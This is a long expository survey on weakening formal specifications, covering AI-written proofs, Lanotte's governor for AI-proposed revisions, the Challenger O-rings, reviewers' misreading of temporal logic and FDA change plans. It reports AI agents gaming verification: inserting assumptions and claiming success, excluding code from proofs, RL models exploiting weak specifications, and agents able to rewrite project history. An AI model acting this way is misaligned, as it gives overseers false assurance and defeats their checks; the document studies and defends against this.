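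A specification can pass this check by describing faulty code exactly. If the example car always brakes after 0.81 s, "the brakes come on after exactly 0.81 s" is strong in Silva and colleagues' sense, but the car still hits the obstacle. "Within 0.5 s" is weak in this sense because it allows both 0.2 and 0.4 s. That is fine because a car has many acceptable ways to stop, unlike a sorting program, which has one right answer. For the car, engineers need to know whether every trace the specification allows meets the requirement.

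**Comparisons with the stated intention** address this more directly. In Amster and colleagues' method, one language model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the two texts. Withholding the requirement keeps the first model from describing what the author wanted instead of what the specification says. For a program that should remove the first item of a list, the first model correctly reported that the specification removes the last.

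On Dafny, the method caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications and accepted about 92% of the good ones. On Lean, another formal language, it caught 88%. Other model-based reviews have done worse. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model used as a judge missed 26% of the faults that their tests revealed. Those tests included inputs that programmers devised to break each other's solutions. Sparser test sets made the specifications look better than they were.

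### Agents that write both the code and the specification

In 2026 AI agents often write a program, its specification and the proof that the two agree, so one agent controls all three. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes agents that wrote verified security software. In an early version, an agent that could not prove some required properties inserted statements telling the verifier to assume them, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the project banned such statements. The agent later excluded parts of the code from verification instead. The project could not ban exclusions completely because some code has to be excluded for good reasons.

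Philipp concludes that an agent "will weaken the question rather than strengthen the code" if that is easier. The project still produced working software at a fraction of the usual cost, and all 49,280 of its proof obligations passed. One surviving fault was a pair of swapped fields in the calculation of an encryption key. No proof covered their order because nobody had specified it. The fault was discovered when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independently written one.

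Training can teach models to exploit weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded language models whenever the verifier accepted their programs. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to exploit specifications that did not require the intended solution. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's error messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results come from different tasks and training methods, so comparing them does not show how much of the first increase came from exploitation.

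One remedy is to check for models that are too strict as well as models that are too permissive. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) use agents to write formal models of existing software and rules the software must obey. They warn that an agent told to match recorded traces may simply weaken the rules. Their system therefore requires each model to allow everything the real software did, which rules out models that are too strict. It also searches each model for states that break the rules, which may expose a model that allows impossible states. The agents must also cite evidence for each rule, such as a code comment or a bug report.

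The system found 249 bugs in 48 programs, and the researchers reproduced all of them in the real code. This is good evidence that the rules forbade some behavior, since a rule that forbids nothing cannot reveal a bug.

### A criterion for justified weakening

These checks can show that a specification is weak, but not whether people had a good reason to weaken it. Three conditions help to separate the cases:

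1. *Independent evidence.* There is evidence for the change that people could have collected even if the system had never failed.
2. *An honest requirement.* The requirement stays the same, or the people responsible change it openly.
3. *A stated loss.* The proposal describes what the old specification forbade and the new one allows.

A tool can partly automate the third condition by searching for a trace that satisfies the new specification but violates the old one. If the new specification raises the maximum braking delay from 0.5 to 0.81 s, one such trace ends with the car hitting an obstacle at 24 km/h.

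| Proposed weakening | Independent evidence | Requirement | Stated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In rain, the car may take 25 minutes for a route instead of 20 | Another vehicle measures 4 m/s² on the wet road | "No collision" stays, and the company announces the new timetable | Five minutes per trip |
| The brakes may come on after 0.81 s instead of 0.5 s | None, only the car's own slow braking | "No collision" no longer follows, and nobody mentions it | None stated |
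| A database may confirm data before storing them permanently | None about the environment, but users want faster writes | The designers change it deliberately | Confirmed data can be lost in a power failure |

The first change meets the criterion, but the second does not. The third is a real case. Cheng and colleagues report that operators can configure the database MongoDB to confirm an entry once most of its servers hold it in memory, before they write it to disk. The designers gave up a guarantee for speed, which seems legitimate if users know about it. Yet nothing in the environment had changed, so the first condition is too strict. When people openly change a requirement, the relevant evidence is about what they need, which can include users' demand for faster writes.

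A failure is often the first sign of drift, and the company may learn about the wet road from a near miss. The first condition still allows this, because engineers can then measure the road separately. The condition also applies only to changes that make the whole specification easier to satisfy. Entering the 0.81 s as an assumption makes the specification stricter, so engineers may rely on the car's own record for that change.

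A team could still satisfy all three conditions by selecting favorable evidence and understating the loss. The record may also be false. *Is This Code Mine?* points out that an agent can write backdated specifications and rewrite a project's history, so a reliable record has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it.

### The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The joint was designed so that gas would never damage the rings. When a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers tested rings with deeper cuts, found that they still sealed, and decided that erosion up to that depth was acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, and the engineers accepted that too, partly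 because each joint had a second ring.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each accepted problem came to seem normal and made the next one easier to accept. Vaughan argues that managers had largely followed the rules, had discussed the damage in formal reviews, and sincerely thought the joint was safe, although many people believed they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the launch schedule.

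On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

Challenger is a hard case for the criterion. The engineers had evidence from outside the flights, from tests on cut rings, and they recorded what they had accepted. On a generous reading, they met the first condition and part of the third. But the tests on cut rings did not show how a ring would behave in the cold. In separate tests in 1985, a compressed ring at 50°F (10°C) had still not sprung back into contact after ten minutes. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). The first condition must therefore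 also require evidence that covers the circumstances in which the weaker rule will apply.

The statement of the loss was also incomplete. NASA had formally concluded in 1982 that the second ring was not a reliable backup, yet people kept citing that ring as a reason to fly.

Critics object that Vaughan's account gives too little weight to pressure and personal responsibility. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the boosters, warned in a July 1985 memo that a failure of the joint could kill people. On the evening before the launch, the company's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, and its managers overruled them. In Vaughan's defence, the same engineers had supported earlier launches, and that evening they struggled to back up their warning with the kind of data NASA expected.

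A more serious problem is that "normalization of deviance" is much easier to apply in hindsight. Organisations accept anomalies all the time, often correctly, and the term does not by itself identify the dangerous ones in advance. Asking whether the evidence covers the new conditions is more useful, because people could have answered that question before the launch. No shuttle had ever flown in such cold weather, and tests of cold O-rings had gone badly.

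## Protecting a core and testing proposed revisions

Before deployment, when nobody yet has a failing system to get past a check, a company can decide which parts of a specification may change and what evidence a change needs. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, works out such a scheme in which an AI system proposes the revisions. A separate program with fixed rules, called the governor, decides whether a proposal takes effect, so nobody has to trust the AI.

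Lanotte's main example is a hospital ward. A sensor raises an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen drops, and staff must then record an intervention. The specification has the form "after A, B follows within *a* to *b* time steps in at least a fraction λ of cases", where A is the alarm, B is the recorded intervention, *a* is 1, *b* is 3, and λ is 90%.

If the ward loses staff, interventions may take longer and the monitor will report repeated violations. These reports alone cannot show whether the old time window no longer suits the ward or patients are in more danger.

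### What a proposal may change

The designers divide both the trigger and the response into a protected part and an adaptable part. The two protected parts form the protected core, which no later revision may change.

| Part | On the ward | Can a revision change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected trigger | A critical alarm, which hospital protocol says staff must escalate | No |
| Adaptable trigger | Any other alarm | Yes |
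| Protected response | A recorded intervention | No |
| Adaptable response | Extra duties, such as a second oxygen reading | Yes |
| The numbers λ, *a* and *b* | 90%, 1 step and 3 steps | Only within a range set in advance |

The rule joins its two triggers with "or", so it covers every critical alarm whatever the AI writes in the adaptable part. It joins the two responses with "and", so a case counts as a success only if staff recorded an intervention. Each revision may replace at most one adaptable part and may also change the numbers. These protections hold with certainty after any number of revisions. In the ward simulation, one proposal dropped the requirement for a recorded intervention, and the governor rejected it without using any data.

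The permitted range works like the preset limits in weakSTL. Only this range limits the deadline, because the core does not include the numbers. In the simulation, the range allows a window of 1 to 8 steps, so a revision can give staff more than twice as long to reach a critical patient without changing the core.

The core also fixes only the formulas. If a learned classifier decides which alarms are critical, an update to the classifier can shrink the protected group without changing any formula. The hospital would have to protect the classifier as well.

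### Alarms that are still open when the rule changes

Suppose an alarm goes off under the 3-step deadline. Two steps later, nobody has responded, and a revision extends the deadline to 8 steps. Staff intervene at step 6. Under Lanotte's rule this is a failure, because the version in force when an obligation arose decides its outcome. For the same reason, an alarm raised under the 8-step deadline and answered at step 6 is a success even if a revision has since shortened the deadline to 3 steps.

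A revision therefore cannot turn a case that is already failing into a success. The rule also gives each version its own success rate. If later revisions could change the outcomes of open cases, a version's success rate would depend partly on what the AI proposed next.

Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, use the opposite convention. In their example, sensors on a patient's body must report within 2 seconds of a request. A new deadline also applies to requests that are already waiting, so changing the deadline can cause an immediate violation. The monitor records which sensors have replied, so if a doctor adds a glucose sensor partway through a request, a thermometer that has already replied does not have to report again.

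This convention suits a patient whose condition has worsened, because the stricter rule applies immediately. It is less suitable for judging a revision, because the revision would change the record used to judge it. A hospital can meet both needs by acting on the new deadline immediately but scoring each open alarm under the old one.

### Why the evidence has to be new

A revision goes through these steps:

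1. A drift detector reports that the ward meets the current specification less often than before.
2. The AI proposes revisions. The governor discards any that change the core or leave the permitted range, and selects one of the rest.
3. The current specification stays in force while the governor scores new alarms under the selected revision.
4. If the scores pass a statistical test, the revision takes effect from the next event.

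The alarms that led the AI to a proposal cannot also serve as evidence for it. If the AI tries eight revisions on 100 old alarms each, and all eight have a true success rate of 89%, the best score will average about 93% by chance. On new alarms, that revision's expected score is 89%, which is below the 90% threshold.

Repeated checking causes a similar problem. If the governor runs an ordinary test after every new alarm, a bad revision gets many chances to pass by luck. Lanotte therefore makes the test stricter at each check. After *q* completed cases with a success share of *p̂*, the lower confidence bound is

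*L* = *p̂* − √( ln(1/δ_*q*) / (2*q*) ), where δ_*q* = 6δ / (π²*q*²).

Here δ is the error probability allowed for the whole test, and δ_*q* is the part allotted to the check after *q* cases. The terms 1/*q*² add up to π²/6, so the parts never total more than δ, however long the test continues. The revision passes as soon as *L* reaches λ.

With δ = 0.0125 and a success share of 98%, the bound after 1,000 alarms is 0.98 − 0.097 = 0.883, which is too low. After 2,000 alarms it is 0.98 − 0.071 = 0.909, and the revision passes.

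The bound applies to the average, over the tested alarms, of each alarm's chance of success given the earlier outcomes. It does not require the alarms to be independent or equally likely to succeed.

Lanotte used artificial data to compare four ways of accepting the best-looking of eight revisions. Each setting had 1,000 runs of up to 6,000 cases, and the threshold was 90%.

| Method | Accepted, true rate 89% | Accepted, true rate 89.9% | Accepted, true rate 98% | Median cases needed at 98% |
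|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary test, run repeatedly | 56 | 190 | 1,000 | 54 |
| Exact test, error divided among checks | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 240 |
| The bound above | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,461 |

The exact test needed about a sixth as many cases as the bound. However, it assumes the cases are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful on a ward where conditions have just changed.

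### One error budget for all revisions

Even a good test makes mistakes if people use it often enough. If an AI proposes 20 bad revisions and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

Lanotte therefore sets one error budget for the lifetime of the system and divides it among all future revisions. With a budget of 5%, the first revision can get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and so on, so the sum never exceeds 5%. The chance that any of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their chances, so the overall chance of an error stays within 5% even if the tests are not independent.

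With a probability of at least 95%, no revision ever takes effect if its average chance of success over the tested cases was below the threshold. This guarantee holds however bad the AI's proposals are, provided that the governor selects each revision before any of its test results are known. Later tests are stricter, but the number of cases required rises slowly. If each revision's share is split equally between two tests, the first revision needs 928 cases without a failure to pass one of the tests at a 90% threshold, and the tenth needs 1,271.

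Statisticians had earlier proposed similar budgets for medical software. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic model. They measured the share of ill patients the model detected and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. Each version was a little worse than the last on one measure and improved by half as much on the other. Under a policy that compared each version only with the latest approved one, the share of ill patients detected fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell by about as much.

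This gradual decline is known as bio-creep. A policy that had an error budget and compared each version with all earlier approved ones kept both measures at about 0.78. Lanotte's thresholds and range are also fixed, so a series of small revisions cannot breach them, though it can still lead to the weakest specification the range permits.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) both apply a lifetime budget to AI systems that modify themselves. In one numerical test by Wu and colleagues, a quick screening accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Their method accepted none but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler method, which tested each change on new data at the 5% level without a lifetime budget, also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than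 theirs. The test therefore supports confirming changes on new data more than it supports the budget.

A shrinking error budget also makes good changes less likely to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated that one small but real improvement, tested on at most 512 observations per attempt, would have a 29% chance of passing at a constant 5% error level but less than a 5% chance at the tenth attempt with the shrinking budget. Restarting the budget would improve the chance of passing but give up the lifetime guarantee. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years and leave smaller changes in between to an automatic policy.

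### How a good average hides critical failures

The ward's overall success rate combines two groups of alarms:

*p* = *w* · *p*(core) + (1 − *w*) · *p*(other),

where *w* is the share of alarms that are critical. If 5% of alarms are critical, staff miss all of those and they answer every other alarm in time, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 95%. The revision passes a 90% threshold although it fails every patient in the critical group. This can happen whenever the critical share is below 10%.

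The protected core does not prevent all the failures from falling on critical patients. The specification still covers critical alarms and requires an intervention, but it tolerates failures in 10% of cases. Lanotte therefore adds a second test, which calculates the same lower bound for critical alarms alone and compares it with a threshold set by the designers. A revision has to pass both tests, which share that revision's part of the error budget.

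In the first experiment on this, every critical response failed and every other response succeeded. Both thresholds were 90%, and each setting had 200 runs.

| Share of critical cases | Overall success rate | Accepted on the average alone | Accepted by both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 200 | 0 |
| 3% | 97% | 200 | 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 200 | 0 |
| 7% | 93% | 167 | 0 |

The 33 missing acceptances in the last row are runs that ended before enough evidence had accumulated.

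The AI that proposed these revisions was an ordinary prediction model, trained on 4,000 artificial tasks to estimate the margin by which a revision would pass the overall test. Nobody had designed it to defeat the governor. It made bad proposals because it optimised the quantity it could observe and never received the success rate for critical cases. However, Lanotte constructed the data to make the failing revision look attractive, so the experiment shows that such proposals can occur but doesn't measure how often they do.

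In a second experiment, critical responses made up 20% of all responses, and their success rate varied, with 100 runs at each rate. All other responses succeeded, so the overall success rate exceeded 90% whenever more than half of the critical responses succeeded. At critical success rates of 80% and 88%, the overall test accepted the revision in every run, while the joint test never accepted it. At 95% and 99%, both tests accepted it in every run.

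At a rate of 92%, the joint test never accepted the revision, although the revision met the threshold. The formula for the bound shows that confirming this rate takes about 32,000 critical cases, and each run contained only about 10,000. The joint test can therefore reject a good revision, or at least delay it for a very long time.

Lanotte also simulated 100 long histories in which the AI proposed one revision after another. Critical cases made up 30% of the total, and their success rate fell in stages from 99% to 97%, 80% and 55%. The overall test alone accepted an average of 4.82 revisions per history, and in 27 histories it accepted at least one while the critical success rate was below 90%. The joint test accepted an average of 2.68 revisions per history, and none while the critical success rate was below 90%.

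The last experiment used the hospital ward again, with 30,000 simulated alarms, about 10% of them critical. The AI proposed extending the window from 1–3 steps to 1–8. Under the longer window, staff responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms but to only 60.8% of critical ones. The overall test accepted the revision after 3,321 alarms, while the joint test never accepted it. Lanotte chose the underlying probabilities to resemble a hospital's routine and did not estimate them from patient data.

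Averages cause the same problem when AI agents rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, point out that an agent may improve on tasks it used to fail while getting worse on tasks it used to complete. They measure performance on the two groups separately and accept a change only if the gains on the first outweigh the largest loss permitted on the second. For example, if the agent fails 20% of tasks and its average score on the rest may change by up to 0.05, the gains must add more than 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to its overall score.

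This rule protects the average score but not any particular task. The average loss on tasks that used to work could be small even if the system failed completely on the few that matter most. Lanotte's second test avoids this because gains elsewhere cannot offset critical failures.

### The cost of testing critical cases

At a 90% threshold, the second test needs 928 critical cases for the first revision, even if none of them fails. If 1% of alarms are critical, the ward has to wait for about 92,800 alarms on average, which takes about two and a half years at 100 alarms a day.

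A 90% threshold is also low for critical alarms, since it allows one patient in ten to be missed. Raising it to 99% increases the number of flawless cases needed from 928 to about 143,000. The exact test would need only about 141 cases at 90% and 2,000 at 99%, if its assumptions held. Much of the larger requirement therefore comes from using a bound that remains valid when success rates change during the test.

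Lanotte advises against classifying more alarms as critical to shorten the wait, because the safety requirement should determine the protected group, not the need for data. A broader group would also include easy cases, which would mask failures on the dangerous ones, as they do in the overall average.

The old specification stays in force while the test runs. On the ward, this mostly causes unnecessary violation reports, but it could be deadly on a wet road, where the example car cannot wait for 928 stops to confirm that it needs to brake earlier. Lanotte's protocol requires the same evidence whether a revision makes the specification stricter or looser. Designers could let stricter guarantees take effect immediately, as long as some controller can still satisfy all the guarantees at once.

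The protocol also allows only one attempt for each version of the specification. If the selected revision never passes, the governor cannot try another, and the old version stays in force indefinitely. Lanotte notes that repeated attempts are possible if each gets its own part of the error budget. The extra computing time is a smaller drawback. Monitoring both versions in parallel took 0.73 microseconds per event instead of 0.24.

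### A revision can pass and still be wrong

New evidence shows that a system meets the revised specification, but not that the specification is good enough. For example, if the permitted range for the overheated car's braking delay goes up to 0.9 s, a revision to 0.9 s would pass both tests even though the car would brake too late to avoid a collision.

To rule this out, the designers have to calculate the range from the requirement. The same applies to the ward, where the joint test would eventually have accepted the longer window if staff had reached 99% of critical patients within 8 steps. The response times do not show whether patients can safely wait that long, which is a medical question.

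The core may be wrong or out of date. The designers choose it before deployment, and the governor never revises it. If the protected trigger is too narrow, the dangerous cases outside it count only towards the overall average. If the protected response demands too much, it blocks revisions that would have been safe. Lanotte recommends protecting only those parts of the response whose absence would be unsafe.

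The second test can also hide failures inside the critical group. If 5% of critical alarms come from newborns and staff miss all of those, the success rate for critical alarms can still be 95%. Designers can add a test for newborns, but only if they think of it in advance, and each new group needs its own data.

Medical knowledge changes too, and a new guideline may replace the intervention that the core requires. The governor has no procedure for this. Wu and colleagues write that a change to the evaluation target needs a separate argument, and that approval under the old rules does not authorise it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) similarly calls for edits to the evaluator that defines correctness to follow different rules from edits that only guide an agent. People should therefore decide whether to change the core.

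Tests on past records cannot guarantee how a revision will perform later. Two wards can have identical records up to the day a revision takes effect and different success rates afterward, for instance because one loses its night nurse. No test of the earlier records can tell them apart. Lanotte states that the guarantee covers only the tested cases, and that extending it to later ones requires a separate assumption that conditions stay stable.

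According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), earlier error budgets for medical software work only if the data keep the same distribution throughout, and drift is a reason to doubt that they will. Feng and colleagues tested their policy in a simulation where two models took turns being the better one. By the end, the approved model detected 63% of ill patients, while the original would have detected 77%.

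Lanotte's bound remains valid under such changes, but it only describes the past. The hospital therefore has to keep monitoring critical alarms after it accepts a revision. It also needs a quick way to return to the old window. The protocol doesn't provide one, because going back counts as a new revision and has to pass the tests again. A simple remedy would be to restore the stricter version automatically when critical responses start to fail.

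**Revisions that are safe separately can be unsafe together.** *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested pairs of individually safe updates to the memory, prompts, skills and tools of AI agents. Together, the updates led to unsafe behaviour in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark and 19 of 1,243 on another. The paper also found 18 sets of three updates that failed although every pair within them was safe.

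In the simplest illustration, one update adds Bob to the group allowed to use the bank accounts on a list, and another adds a new account to the list. Together they give Bob access to the new account. Testing the second update with the first already in force would reveal this only if Bob happened to try the account during the test.

Specifications can fail in the same way. The example car has 1.4 m to spare, which is enough for either a longer reaction time or weaker braking, but not both. If one team tests the longer reaction time on dry roads and another tests the weaker braking with fast computers, each revision can pass on its own.

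## Who approves a revised requirement, and what they can check

If one team gives the example car a longer reaction time and another accepts weaker braking, somebody has to notice that both changes use the same spare 1.4 m. Companies often leave this to sign-off, a responsible person's recorded approval of a revised specification before it takes effect. A sign-off can mean at least three things:

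- The formula says what the people who proposed it meant.
- The risk that remains under the new specification is acceptable.
- A named person takes responsibility for the decision.

Suppose an engineer signs the proposal "the brakes come on within 0.81 s". The engineer can confirm that the formula matches the proposal, but skill in logic doesn't help anyone decide whether the company should let its cars hit pedestrians at 24 km/h. Someone can take responsibility for a revision only if they have the power to stop it; being open to blame isn't enough. If one signature covers checking the formula, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and taking responsibility, each person involved can assume that somebody else checked the rest.

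Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets people's needs. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them. If so, preventing accidents depends in large part on the people who approve a specification. Several experiments have tested how well people can tell what a formula allows.

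### Can people tell what a formula allows?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim. None had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by the red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and an STL specification that limited how the blue team could move, and chose one of three answers:

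- *Valid*: every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- *Invalid, no plan*: nothing the blue team can do satisfies the specification.
- *Invalid, blue can lose*: some plan satisfies the specification and still loses.

Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned more money for more correct answers.

On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

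Participants were right more often than not when a specification was valid, but usually wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is dangerous when reviewing a weakened requirement, because a specification that is too weak still allows plenty of good behaviour, and the reviewer has to find the bad behaviour it also allows.

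Thirteen participants said they were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28). These participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A company therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence as a sign that a specification is sound.

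Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text, and decision trees. They detected no difference in accuracy between the formats, although participants preferred the English. The difficulty therefore can't come only from the symbols. Someone reading the English version still has to work out everything the specification allows.

### Misreading "always" and "until"

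People who have studied LTL have similar trouble with it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports several years of tests on students and researchers. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants translated formulas into English well but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. They misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and they left out "always" or "eventually" or added one where it didn't belong.

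If the example car's braking rule is written as *near → brake*, without "always", it applies only to the first step of the trace. A car that starts on an empty street then satisfies the rule even if it later ignores every obstacle. Similarly, *brake until stopped* requires the car to stop at some point, but a reader may think it only forbids releasing the brakes early. Greenman and colleagues point out that a verification tool does not protect against such mistakes, because it checks the formula as written.

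Their participants also judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found more right than wrong in almost every group. The exception was in one round of the study, where students judging traces that violated the formula were not detectably right more often than wrong. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the grid game, because the people and the tasks were different. Still, judging one trace is a much smaller task than judging all the traces a formula allows.

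Older experiments with Z, another specification language, support the same conclusion. Siu and colleagues describe how trained computer scientists relied on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned familiar things. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. In a later study, students answered 89% of questions correctly when recognising symbols, but only 63% when interpreting incomplete operations.

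### Making reviewers draw examples

Hurley, Siu and colleagues tried to improve people's judgments of specifications with a method from teaching. They gave 55 people a simpler game, in which a blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep away from stationary red players. Participants judged whether a specification was valid or invalid. A control group answered directly. Two other groups first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". Software told one of these two groups whether each route satisfied the specification.

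| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Each group had only about 15 members after the researchers excluded people who had given up, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 16 percentage points from drawing routes with feedback. The extra work did not help dramatically, but it may still have helped.

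Example routes might help little unless one of them loses, which would show that the specification is invalid. Three winning routes don't show that every route wins. Hurley and colleagues found that when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed the routes that lost.

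One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the target in time. A falsifier does the same thing when it searches for a run that violates the specification.

The 45% from the grid game is not an estimate of how often real approvals go wrong. The participants had just learned the rules, worked alone in a single session and risked only a smaller payment if they were wrong. Siu and colleagues explicitly avoid applying their numbers to real robots. Engineers who review a braking rule know their system and can use tools, so they may do much better. But their specifications are usually longer, and their employer may want them to approve the rule. The tendency to overlook bad traces is more likely to carry over to real approvals, because it also appeared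 in the experiments on Z and, more weakly, in the LTL data.

### Showing reviewers what would change

A tool can find bad traces and show them to reviewers, who would otherwise have to imagine them. Hurley and colleagues suggest searching for a varied set of traces that only just satisfy an STL formula. Siu and colleagues propose showing examples next to the specification, or asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

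For a revision, the most informative traces are those that the new version allows and the old one forbade. If the braking-delay limit rises from 0.5 to 0.81 s, all of these qualify:

| Delay in the trace | What the reviewer sees at 15 m/s on a dry road |
|---|---|
| 0.55 s | The car stops 0.7 m short of the obstacle |
| 0.70 s | The car hits the obstacle at 17 km/h |
| 0.81 s | The car hits the obstacle at 24 km/h |

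A reviewer who sees only the trace with a 0.55 s delay may well think the change is harmless. The people who want the revision should therefore not choose the examples. A fixed rule is safer, such as showing the trace with the lowest robustness value for "no collision" and a few others drawn at random.

This search also exposes changes that are hard to see in the formula. Suppose someone adds the assumption "the road is always dry". The two versions then differ on a trace in which the car crosses a single puddle, which makes the assumption false, and later hits a pedestrian on a dry street. Anyone can see the problem in the trace, but few reviewers would work it out from the added clause.

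If the old version was stricter in some ways and looser in others, reviewers also need traces that the old version allowed and the new one forbids. For example, the wet-road revision raises the braking threshold from 25 to 36 m, so it forbids a trace in which a car drives normally until it is 30 m from a parked van and then stops comfortably. Reviewers can use such traces to see what driving behavior the revision gives up for the extra safety.

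The tool should apply all pending revisions together and search for a trace that satisfies the resulting rules but violates the requirement. Comparing the old and new versions of only one rule would still miss the problem with the two teams. The car stops about 0.2 m short of the obstacle if either the reaction time is 0.58 s or braking is 6.5 m/s², but it hits the obstacle at 13 km/h if both changes apply.

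Examples show what can happen but not how often, so one vivid crash could lead people to reject a good revision. Some crashes are possible under any realistic specification, for instance when a crate falls onto the road 10 m ahead, so the display has to show which assumptions held. The search for examples also uses a model of the environment, which may omit the condition that changed. Nobody in either experiment saw traces selected this way. The argument for using them is based on evidence that people judge single traces better than whole formulas, and it still needs a direct test.

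*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further, with a method that doesn't require people to work with formulas. A person labels traces as good or bad and answers questions in ordinary language, and the method uses these responses to infer a formula in a version of LTL for finite traces. The paper leaves a study with human users and a way to handle wrong labels to future work. Both matter given the results above, because a reviewer who mislabels a dangerous trace as good will get a formula that allows it.

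None of this shows whether a risk is acceptable. Two people can agree that the revised rule lets a car stop 0.2 m from a pedestrian but disagree about whether it should. In regulated industries, the law partly determines who makes that judgement and which changes require it to be made again.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices seek approval for future changes in advance. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has not needed a new submission for a change that follows a *predetermined change control plan* the agency has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

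- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The 2024 edition recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples are retraining a model on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting a device to a subgroup of its intended patients. Every change must stay within the device's intended use and should maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness.

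The FDA decides whether to authorise the plan, together with the device. After that, the manufacturer decides whether each change meets the plan's criteria, and documents the decision. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If a change fails its criteria or isn't in the plan, the manufacturer will probably need to make a new submission before introducing it. Deviating from the plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

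Such a plan mostly allows the learned component to change while the guarantees stay fixed. A manufacturer can retrain a model that misses too many ill patients. To lower the acceptance criterion instead, it has to change the plan's protocol, and the FDA expects changes to a plan to generally require a new submission.

One rule offers some protection against bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over successive approvals. Many devices reach the US market by being substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the predicate as it was before any changes under that plan. The protection is incomplete because a changed version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

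The FDA will also consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for these updates. These boundaries resemble the preset ranges for STL limits, except that a regulator reviews them before anyone uses them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must show in a *conformity assessment* that the system meets these requirements. A system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment.

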